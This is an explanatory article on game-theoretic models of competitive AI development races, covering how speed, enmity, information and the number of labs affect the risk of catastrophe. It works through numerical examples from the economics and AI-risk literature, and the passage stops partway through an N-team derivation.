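# AI development races as games with many players and shared resources

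## What does it mean to model an AI race as a game with many players?

In an AI race, companies, laboratories or states compete to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence, or to lead the market for it. Speed and safety draw on the same staff, money and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity a developer uses), so more of one usually means less of the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for additional testing. If the technology can also cause a catastrophe, a developer that rushes endangers both its rivals and people who have no part in the race.

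Game theory studies situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Researchers have applied it to AI races since at least 2013, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a race among n teams. Much of the later work has only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a frontrunner and a laggard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh use a game between two firms to analyse a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow capability development until safety research catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, which fits a race between the United States and China, though it acknowledges that the real race may have more than two players, including private companies and smaller states. Two-player games are easier to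 solve, but they leave out some things that matter a good deal for safety, as a small example shows.

### Players, actions and payoffs

Modelling an AI race as a game means specifying the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. The players are developers, meaning any company, laboratory or state that chooses how fast and how safely to build AI. A developer's actions could, for instance, be releasing a model now or testing it for three more months. Its payoff might be profit, market leadership or survival, weighted by how likely each is.

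An invented example illustrates all the concepts below. Three equally able labs each choose once, without seeing the others' choices, between Careful (speed 1) and Fast (speed 2). One of them wins a prize worth 100, and each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. Each lab that chooses Fast multiplies everyone's chance of survival by q. With q = 0.9, each Fast lab creates a separate one-in-ten chance of a disaster that leaves all three with nothing. A lab's payoff is 100 multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance that everyone survives.

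Published models are richer than this. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from a full pause to flat-out racing, and change it at any moment. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each lab chooses the share of its compute that goes into capability research. Models also differ in who suffers when things go wrong. In Gan's model, as in the example, a catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake. In the game that Domingos and Han gave human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the risk is private, so a company that suffers a disaster loses only its own winnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends that game beyond two companies and keeps the risk private.

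### Who wins: the contest success function

The rule "chance of winning proportional to speed" is a contest success function, a formula that turns the players' efforts, speeds or arrival dates into their chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to a production function, except that the inputs work against each other, because a player's chance rises with its own effort and falls with everyone else's. If all three labs are Careful, each wins with probability 1/3. If one goes Fast, it wins with probability 2/(2+1+1), or 1/2, and the other two each win with probability 1/4.

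The formula also determines how much speed affects the chance of winning. In the most common version, modellers raise each player's effort to a power μ before comparing them. The example uses μ = 1, which gives a lab that goes Fast alone a one in two chance of winning. At μ = 2, its chance would be two in three. At μ = 0, speed has no effect and every player is equally likely to win. As μ grows without limit, the fastest player's chance of winning approaches certainty.

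That version depends on the ratio of efforts, so doubling everyone's effort doesn't change anyone's chances. A second family of contest functions depends on the differences between efforts. Skaperdas (1996) derived both from basic axioms in *Contest success functions*. Gan uses the difference form with arrival dates in place of efforts, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a lab that is one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. These parameters are assumptions about how much being first is worth, not estimates from observed AI races, and the conclusions can depend on them.

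### Three games in one example

A best response is the action that gets a player the most, given what the others do. An action is dominant if it is the best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined it from the start for any number of players. We can find the equilibria of the example by comparing one lab's two actions for each thing its rivals might do.

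| Rivals going Fast | Payoff from Careful | Payoff from Fast | q = 0.9 (Careful / Fast) | q = 0.65 (Careful / Fast) | q = 0.5 (Careful / Fast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 | 100 × 2/4 × q = 50q | 33.3 / 45.0 | 33.3 / 32.5 | 33.3 / 25.0 |
| One | 100 × 1/4 × q = 25q | 100 × 2/5 × q² = 40q² | 22.5 / 32.4 | 16.3 / 16.9 | 12.5 / 10.0 |
| Both | 100 × 1/5 × q² = 20q² | 100 × 2/6 × q³ = 33.3q³ | 16.2 / 24.3 | 8.5 / 9.2 | 5.0 / 4.2 |

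With q = 0.9, Fast has the higher payoff in every row, so it is dominant and all three labs go Fast. Each gets 24.3, whereas each would have got 33.3 if all had been Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player has a dominant action but all of them do worse when they all take it than if they had cooperated. Because all three labs sped up, each still has its original one-in-three chance of the prize, but they now face a 27 percent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9³).

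With q = 0.65, neither action is dominant. A lab whose rivals are both Careful does slightly better by staying Careful (33.3 against 32.5), but if even one rival goes Fast, it does slightly better by going Fast too. All-Careful and all-Fast are therefore both Nash equilibria, and all-Careful is much better, at 33.3 each against 9.2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story they trace to Rousseau and Hume in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives a two-player version in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the player who defects gets 2. A player who is certain the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too, but one who has enough doubt does better to defect. In the three-lab example, a lab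 does better to go Fast if it puts the chance of each rival going Fast above roughly one in three.

With q = 0.5, Careful is dominant. A lab that went Fast alone would raise its chance of winning by half but also halve the chance that there is anything to win, so its expected payoff would fall.

The boundaries follow from the table. If both rivals are Careful, Fast is the better choice when 50q is more than 33.3, that is, when q is above 0.667. If both rivals are Fast, it is the better choice when 33.3q³ is more than 20q², that is, when q is above 0.6. The game is a stag hunt when q is between these two values. They differ because doubling its speed raises a lab's chance of winning by half against Careful rivals and by two thirds against Fast ones.

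So the labs behave worst when the danger is moderate. At q = 0.7, each Fast lab has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster, Fast is still dominant, and the overall chance of disaster is 66 percent. At q = 0.5, each Fast lab would be more dangerous, and self-interest keeps all the labs Careful. Domingos and Han's two-company game has the same order of regimes if each company must be either always safe or always unsafe. The only equilibrium is unsafe when the maximum private risk is below about 0.515, both outcomes are equilibria from there to about 0.921, and only the safe one remains above that.

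A more decisive contest can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger stays the same. If q stays at 0.65 and μ rises to 2, a lone Fast lab gets 100 × 4/6 × 0.65 = 43.3, well above 33.3, and Fast becomes dominant. People disagree about which game the real race resembles, as the title of the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows.

### What each lab leaves out of its sums

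An externality is an effect on others that the person making a choice has no reason to take into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the harm that AI systems may do to third parties as a typical market failure of this kind, because developers do not bear all the costs to society.

In the example, a lab that switches to Fast affects its rivals in two ways. Suppose all three labs start Careful at q = 0.9 and one switches. If speed carried no danger, the switch would raise the Fast lab's expected prize from 33.3 to 50 and lower each rival's from 33.3 to 25, a transfer of 16.7 that leaves the total at 100. The danger then reduces every lab's expected prize by a tenth, which is 5 for the Fast lab and 2.5 for each rival. Overall, the Fast lab gains 11.7 and bears only half of the 10 that its switch destroys. Gan also separates these two effects, calling the transfer business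 stealing and the danger that falls on others the hazard externality. Economists know business stealing well from ordinary markets, where it is often harmless or even useful. Here it does damage because it rewards labs for creating the hazard.

Sharing the risk of disaster lowers the labs' payoffs without making them more careful, because the danger a lab's rivals create doesn't affect its own choice. In the row of the table where both rivals are Fast, their hazard multiplies the lab's payoff from either option by q², so it doesn't change which option is better. If each Fast lab risked only its own winnings, as in Domingos and Han's game, the boundaries would still be 0.6 and 0.667, but each lab would get 30 instead of 24.3 when all are Fast at q = 0.9.

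All-Careful is the best joint outcome for the labs whenever q is below 1, because some lab wins the prize at any speed and each Fast lab only lowers the chance that anyone survives to benefit from it. It may not be the best outcome for the public. Gan says explicitly that labs choosing a pace jointly would not account for what customers gain or what people outside the industry stand to lose, and the joint optimum in most of the models leaves these out too.

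### What a third player adds

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that its two-player analysis extends to n players because the loss from shared ruin cancels out of each comparison between two players. That may well be right about the comparisons, but adding a third lab makes new actions possible.

An enforceable pact between two labs covers everybody if they are the whole industry, but a third lab can stay out of it. Suppose labs A and B sign a pact to be Careful at q = 0.9, while lab C stays out and goes Fast. C gets 45, and A and B get 22.5 each, which is less than the 24.3 they each got when everyone was racing. The pact makes the world safer but leaves its members worse off. At q = 0.8, the members do gain from the pact, getting 20 each instead of 17.1, but C gets 40. Every lab would then want a pact to exist but prefer to stay out of it.

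A coalition can also lead the remaining players to cooperate. In the earlier stag hunt at q = 0.65, all three labs are stuck at Fast and get 9.2 each. No lab gains by switching alone, because a lone Careful lab gets 8.5. If A and B switch together, they get 16.3 each, and C's best response is then to be Careful as well. As long as A and B stay Careful until C responds, all three labs end up with 33.3. A pact with the same terms backfires at q = 0.9.

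The reverse question is how many defectors a safe equilibrium can tolerate. *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, a paper on critical mass, measures this by the largest group that can break away without gaining from it and without giving anyone else a reason to follow. At q = 0.65 the all-Careful equilibrium tolerates no defectors, because one Fast lab makes Fast the best response for the others. At q = 0.61 it tolerates one, because the remaining labs still prefer Careful, with a payoff of 15.3 against 14.9 for Fast. A two-player game has no intermediate levels between tolerating no defectors and Careful being dominant, but a game with ten developers would have many, and it would matter a great deal which one described the industry.

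Restraint by one lab also helps several rivals at once. Suppose all three labs are racing at q = 0.9 and A alone slows down. A loses 8.1, falling from 24.3 to 16.2, while B and C each gain 8.1, rising from 24.3 to 32.4. A bears the whole loss, and its rivals together gain twice that amount. In a two-lab version of the game, A would lose 10.5 by slowing down and its rival would gain 19.5, so the rival could pay A to slow down and still come out ahead. With three labs, neither B nor C gains anything by covering A's loss alone. They would have to share the payment, and each would prefer that the other made it.

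The number of labs can also change how rivals react to restraint. In Gan's model, when one of N labs slows slightly from the common racing pace, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab's business is worth without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. That threshold is 0 for two labs, so the rival always slows, but it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four. From a two-player model, one would therefore conclude that rivals always respond to restraint by slowing at least a little, but in Gan's model this is guaranteed only when there are two players.

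Economists studied many-player choices like this long before anyone applied them to AI. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) began with a magazine report on why ice hockey players would not choose to wear helmets. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and according to the report, helmets would spread only through fear of injury or a rule making them mandatory. The definition of a prisoner's dilemma also needs care when there are many players. In a two-player dilemma, one player's cooperation always benefits the other. With three or more players, the dominance of defection does not guarantee that each additional cooperator helps everyone else or raises the total payoff, so a modeller has to check both. Both hold in the three-lab example.

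### Four things that "sharing" can mean

Proposals to soften a race often involve sharing something, and four different arrangements are easy to run together.

- Dividing a fixed pool of compute spreads the same chips over more labs, which is the change that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study when they let an industry fragment.
- Pooling compute and data by agreement gives several labs the use of the same machines or datasets, on terms they have negotiated.
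- Publishing discoveries hands a lab's findings to every rival, including rivals that give nothing back.
- Splitting the prize leaves the research separate and gives those who do not win a part of the winner's gains, as in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

Pooling and publishing are forms of resource sharing, and splitting the prize is prize sharing. Dividing a pool is not really sharing, because no lab gets to use another's chips. These arrangements act on different parts of the game. An equal split of the prize, for example, would leave a lab in the three-lab race nothing to gain from speed, since going Fast alone at q = 0.9 would lower its payoff from 33.3 to 30. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) adds joint testing of models for dangerous flaws and common safety benchmarks to the list of cooperative schemes, and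 treats when any of these reduces competitive pressure in practice as an open question.

### The patent race as ancestor

Most of this modeling comes from the economics of patent races. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms that each pay for a random discovery date. Spending more makes an early date more likely, and the first firm to discover takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total effective effort, the same form as in the three-lab example. As more firms enter, each spends less, yet the first discovery comes sooner, and the firms together spend more than is socially efficient because each ignores how its effort affects the others' chances. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) likewise finds that competition in research can make innovation faster than is socially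 optimal. In both models, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead. In a patent race, too much haste wastes money. The AI models add a disaster that grows more likely with haste, and a choice about how much safety to give up for speed.

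## How much safety does each team give up to win?

In the three-lab example, each lab chose between two speeds, and luck helped decide who won. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose exactly how careful to be and removed the luck. Several later models of AI races extend this model or start from a disagreement with it.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is how fast it could build the AI with no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Capabilities are drawn independently, with every value from 0 to a maximum M equally likely.

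The ceiling M (µ in the paper) determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds at most one point to its score. When M is 10, that point rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but when M is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes fewer precautions.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A disaster gives every team 0. A success gives the winner 1 and every other team 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Hatred between teams can make e high, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that e can also be high because the technology is so powerful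 that coming second leaves a team much worse off. The "winner's advantage" in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* enters the payoffs in the same way.

### When every team knows every capability

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9, enmity is 0.5, and every team knows these values. How careful the leader can be depends on how tempted the second team is to overtake it. Δ is the leader's capability margin over the second team, here 0.2, and s is the leader's safety level.

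1. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
2. To win instead, it has to push its score above the leader's, which means a safety level just under s − Δ. It then wins for certain, and its payoff is just under s − Δ.
3. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s. Rearranged, that is es > Δ, or s > Δ/e.
4. The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it wants the highest safety level that doesn't provoke the second team. That is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

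With these numbers the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. At 0.4, the second team would get 0.2 whether it won or lost, so it has nothing to gain by trying to win. Its own safety level in equilibrium is 0.2, which leaves both teams' scores at 1.0, with the leader very slightly ahead. The third team couldn't reach 1.0 even with no precautions.

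If all three teams had been completely safe, the same leader would have won, with a payoff of 1 instead of the 0.4 it gets in equilibrium. The other two would have got 0.5 each instead of 0.2. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no team can do better by being the only one to stop cutting safety.

### When teams know less

At the other extreme, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed.

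Ignorant teams are all in the same position, so in the symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/M. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is es × ε/M.
- If it was going to win anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous AI. That costs ε × 1/n.

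The two balance at s = M/(en). If this value is more than 1, every team is completely safe. For example, with three teams, e = 0.5 and M = 2, the value is 1.33, so there is no risk.

In the remaining case, private information, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The same balancing of a small gain against a small loss gives a team of capability x a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are more careful because they are likely to win anyway. In the example the divisor is 2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

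The same three teams face a risk of 0, 30 or 60 percent, depending on whether they know no one's capability, only their own or everyone's. I chose teams with similar capabilities, which affects these risks.

If the second team's capability had been 0.9 instead of 1.2, the leader would have been completely safe with public information, but its safety level would still have been only 0.7 with private information.

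### Skill, enmity and the number of teams

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives the risk of disaster for the race as a whole. With k standing for e(n − 1) + 1, the formulas are:

- No information: 1 − M/(en), falling to 0 once M reaches en.
- Private information: 1 − nM/((n + 1)k) while M is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)Mⁿ) from there on.
- Public information: 1 − M/(e(n + 1)) while M is below e. Above that, add (M − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)Mⁿ).

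Armstrong and colleagues plot the results for two and five teams. Their formulas give these risks, in percent:

| Teams and enmity | M = 1 (none / private / public) | M = 2 (none / private / public) | M = 4 (none / private / public) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 / 67 / 67 | 0 / 33 / 42 | 0 / 8 / 23 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 / 56 / 42 | 0 / 19 / 23 | 0 / 5 / 12 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 / 83 / 83 | 60 / 67 / 67 | 20 / 33 / 45 |
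| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60 / 72 / 67 | 20 / 44 / 45 | 0 / 4 / 27 |

Risk falls as skill matters more, whatever the teams know. When skill hardly matters (M close to 0), teams take no precautions in the only equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change M much, since it depends largely on the technology. Funders could, however, favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

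Lower enmity also reduces the risk, but how much depends on what the teams know. For two teams at M = 1, halving enmity eliminates the risk if neither team knows either team's capability, but only reduces it from 67 to 56 percent if each knows its own.

Adding teams usually makes the race less safe. With public information, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and the average lead among n teams is M/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. With private information, however, five teams are slightly safer than two at e = 0.5 and M = 4, and the curves for two and five teams cross at an M of about 3.8. This is because only weak teams take risks in that setting, and five teams are seldom all weak. Later models with other assumptions give mixed results on the effect of adding developers.

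### Why knowing more can be worse

The same reasoning explains the paper's best-known result, that the risk can be much higher with public information than with private. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weaker still. As M grows, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/Mⁿ. With public information, a strong leader also cuts corners if a strong rival is close behind, and the chance of a close race shrinks only in proportion to 1/M. For five teams at e = 1 and M = 10, the risk is about 0.5 percent with private information and 22 percent with public.

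The abstract states the result too broadly, implying that danger rises whenever teams know more. In the formulas, teams that know only their own capability are never safer than teams that know no one's, but also learning their rivals' capabilities can make them safer. Two teams with an enmity of 0.1 and M = 1 face a risk of 39 percent if each knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if both capabilities are public. When enmity is that low, a lead of 0.1 is enough to make the leading team completely safe, but a team can't rely on a lead it can't see. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information for two teams until M reaches about 1.67. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016), the journal version, kept the broad statement and added the condition that the results would have to persist in more realistic models.

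Emery-Xu and colleagues built one such model for two states, in which luck again affects who wins. They use the difference form of the contest success function, where a number m sets how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. In their main simulation (e = 0.9, M = 1.44), public information is more dangerous than private only when m is above about 6. Below that, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning too little to justify the risk, even for states that know they are evenly matched.

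Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In the late 1950s, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up fast. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the case of Sputnik, public information set off a race. The launch showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the space race followed. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it, because they were picked to fit and a missile build-up is not the same as skimping on safety in a laboratory.

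In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI labs regularly published capability results while still investing significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's predictions. This is at most suggestive evidence against the model, which also allows full safety when the leader's margin is large or enmity is low. The implications for disclosure depend a good deal on how rivals use what they learn, which later work examines.

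### What the assumptions leave out

The race in the model ends when one team wins, so a runner-up that finishes a week later with a far less safe system adds no danger. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the winner-take-all assumption may be wrong if several developers finish at about the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery or proliferation makes the technology impossible to monopolise. Any of these would probably lower e, since teams would lose less by coming second, which makes the race safer according to the formulas. But they would also lead to more systems being in use, and the formulas include the risk from only one of them.

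The 2013 model's related assumption that only the winner's precautions matter looks too optimistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's level and the loser's, which could be the case if both run dangerous tests during development. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its care would partly benefit a rival that wins. If the two levels count equally and e = 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55 percent as much safety as they would if only the winner's level counted, in cases where they would already have chosen less than full safety. Gan goes further and lets a catastrophe start at any lab during development.

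Each team also chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams repeatedly cutting precautions in response to one another as a way they might reach the equilibrium, but the model does not include these steps. If teams can observe and respond to one another, a close race is not necessarily the most dangerous case, nor a wide gap the safest. In the 2013 model with public information, the winner takes no precautions when the top two teams are exactly level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, two level firms can both pause in equilibrium if the danger is high enough and they are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and others, using a dynamic model, found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In a milder case in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that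 is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Teams in this model also cannot decline to race, so it leaves out one effect of enmity. Lower enmity makes teams safer once they are racing, but it also makes losing less frightening, which could make them more willing to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a model in which states can defect into a race, but it treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that correcting it could make defection more tempting in some cases.

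The model also leaves out sharing, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend it. They suggest that building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging projects would reduce enmity. Prize sharing is easy to represent this way, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models it as a cut in effective enmity. Sharing discoveries is harder to represent, because it would presumably also bring the teams' capabilities closer together. With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the capability margin divided by enmity, so an exchange that halved both would leave the danger unchanged. The model can't represent pacts over time either, because each team moves only once and neither could punish a breach later. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies one such pact, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of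 work in return.

The model's most basic assumption is that every gain in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. Miles Brundage questioned this in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If customers reward careful firms, or if useful AI has to work closely with people for long periods, some safety work would raise a team's score. A note in the same guide supports the model against Bostrom's suggestion that a race might push precautions down to the minimum. A team that takes no precautions would gain nothing of value by winning, so it would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better outcome. The equilibria are consistent with this, since with public information safety falls to zero only when the two best teams are exactly level, and otherwise the leader keeps as much safety as its lead allows.

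## When does unsafe development spread among competitors who copy success?

Each team in the 2013 model works out its best safety level from what it knows about its rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead examines what happens if developers copy whoever is doing well. It uses evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when players imitate the more successful ones. The field began in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals. As Han explains in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a strategy's payoff plays the part of biological fitness, and that payoff depends on what the other players do.

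### The rules of the repeated race

Developers compete to be the first to dominate some field through AI, which takes W steps of development. In each round, a team plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play lowers the team's payoff by c and moves it forward one step. Unsafe play doesn't lower the payoff and moves the team forward s steps, where s is more than 1. A team that always plays unsafe therefore finishes in W/s rounds. With W = 100 and s = 1.5, it finishes in about 67 rounds, while a team that always plays safe takes 100.

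In every round, the teams also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie for first split the prize.

Unsafe play carries two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out everything a team has earned, including the prize. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of this setback, and a team that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The second is that customers find out about a team's unsafe work, which happens with probability p_fo in each round. They then don't use its product, so the team earns nothing from the market that round.

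Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If nobody monitors the teams (p_fo = 0), two safe teams earn 1 each per round, which is half the market minus the cost of safety. A safe team facing an unsafe one earns 0.6 while its rival earns 2.4, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gave its human players the same round payoffs. Within a single round, a team earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so the two risks are the only reason to play safe.

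### How copying selects a strategy

Teams in the model follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team plays safe in the first round and then does whatever its rival did in the round before. In a larger group, it stays safe only as long as everyone else does.

Han and colleagues usually simulate 100 teams, each equally likely to race against any other. From time to time, one team compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. If teams A and B have average payoffs f_A and f_B, A copies B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))). This probability is one half when the payoffs are equal and close to one when B's is much higher. A larger β makes copying depend more strongly on the difference in payoffs.

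In the model, teams very rarely try a strategy at random, so each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. Almost all the time, therefore, every team uses the same strategy, and the long-run outcome depends on how easily one strategy can replace another.

Safe play is risk-dominant if it gives a team a higher expected payoff than unsafe play against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a large population with only these two strategies, a lone safe team is then more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe team is to convert a safe one.

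### The short race between two teams

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the market. In the main example B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4. We can then ignore b and c, which leaves these payoffs per round, in units of B/W:

| Own strategy | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

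The speed s appears in the bottom row because an unsafe winner collects the prize after fewer rounds, which raises its average payoff per round.

Two comparisons give the two boundaries.

1. Teams are better off all safe than all unsafe if 1/2 is more than (1 − p_r)s/2. Rearranged, that is p_r > 1 − 1/s.
2. Copying favours safe play if the top row adds up to more than the bottom row, that is, if 1/2 is more than (1 − p_r)(s + s/2). Rearranged, that is p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

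At s = 1.5, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe play spreads and leaves the teams better off. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where safe play spreads and is also better for the teams. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe play spreads even though all the teams would do better if they were all safe. Both boundaries rise when the unsafe team is faster. At s = 3, the dilemma zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89.

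The conditional strategy doesn't change this, because a conditionally safe team loses ground to an unsafe rival in the first round, never catches up, and misses the prize just as an always-safe team does. Monitoring doesn't change it either. If customers discover that a team is unsafe, the team loses its share of a small market for one round, but it keeps its speed and can still win the prize.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, connect such models to Nash equilibrium. If only one of the two uniform outcomes is an equilibrium, copying leads to it, and if both are, copying leads to the risk-dominant one. In the table above, all-safe is an equilibrium when (1 − p_r)s is less than 1/2, so at s = 1.5 p_r must be above 0.67. All-unsafe is almost always an equilibrium, because a lone safe team never wins the prize. With the values Han and colleagues use for the short race, including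 p_fo = 0.5, it stops being one only when p_r reaches about 0.98. The dilemma zone is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p_r is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt in which copying leads to the worse equilibrium when p_r is between 0.67 and 0.78.

The difference affects how fast unsafe play spreads. At p_r = 0.6, if one team in a safe population of 100 turns unsafe, its strategy has a 64 percent chance of taking over, according to the formulas (with β = 0.1, and leaving out the conditional strategy). At p_r = 0.7, the chance is about 1 in 2,600. Unsafe play still dominates in the long run at 0.7, because a lone safe team has an even smaller chance of converting an unsafe population. But an industry that started out safe might well stay safe for longer than matters in practice. Similarly, an industry that started out unsafe might well stay unsafe in the compliance zone, since at p_r =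 0.9 a lone safe team has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of converting it. Real developers may get only one race, whereas the zones describe where a population spends most of its time over a very long period.

### Two assumptions behind the boundaries

The model averages payoffs per round, so finishing early is valuable in itself. This makes sense if a developer can start on something else once the race is over, or if everyone benefits from having the technology sooner. If the model counted total payoffs instead, two unsafe teams would share the same prize as two safe ones but would risk losing it. All-safe would then be the better joint outcome at any p_r above zero, and the innovation zone would disappear. The three-lab example at the start counts total payoffs, so all-Careful is always the best joint outcome there.

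The model also assumes that if an unsafe winner has a setback, nobody gets the prize, not even a safe rival that is still working. This could be realistic if an accident turned the public against the whole technology. But if a surviving rival could collect the prize, safe developers would benefit when unsafe ones failed. The boundaries at s = 1.5 would then move to about 0.58 and 0.59, and the dilemma zone would almost vanish.

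### From two teams to N

In the supporting information to their paper, Han and colleagues extend the race to N teams. Suppose k of them are safe in some round. The combined speed of the group is then k + s(N − k), and the payoffs from that round are:

- A safe team gets (1 − p_fo) × b/(k + s(N − k)) + p_fo × b/k − c. If all N teams are safe, it simply gets b/N − c.
- An unsafe team gets (1 − p_fo) × sb/(k + s(N − k)).

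Customers are assumed to find out about either all the unsafe teams in a round or none, which keeps the formulas simple. *Humans Are More Diverse* uses the same rule, but without monitoring, in its races with three to five companies. With five teams, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no monitoring, a single unsafe team earns 1.09 per round, while each of the four safe teams loses 0.27.

The prize favors unsafe teams even more. Speed alone determines who finishes first, so a single unsafe team beats any number of safe ones by finishing in W/s rounds instead of W. If it avoids a setback, it wins all of B. Safe teams share B only if every team in the race is safe, and each then gets B/N.

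Dividing the prize by N instead of 2 affects the all-safe and all-unsafe outcomes equally, so the lower boundary from comparing them is still 1 − 1/s.

The test for the upper boundary is whether a team does better safe or unsafe if it thinks every number of unsafe rivals from 0 to N − 1 is equally likely. We can add up the payoffs over these cases, again in units of B/W.

1. A safe team gets 1/N when it has no unsafe rivals and 0 in all other cases, so its total is 1/N.
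2. An unsafe team shares the prize with its unsafe rivals. It gets (1 − p_r)s if it has none, half of that if it has one, and so on down to 1/N of it. Its total is (1 − p_r)sH_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N.
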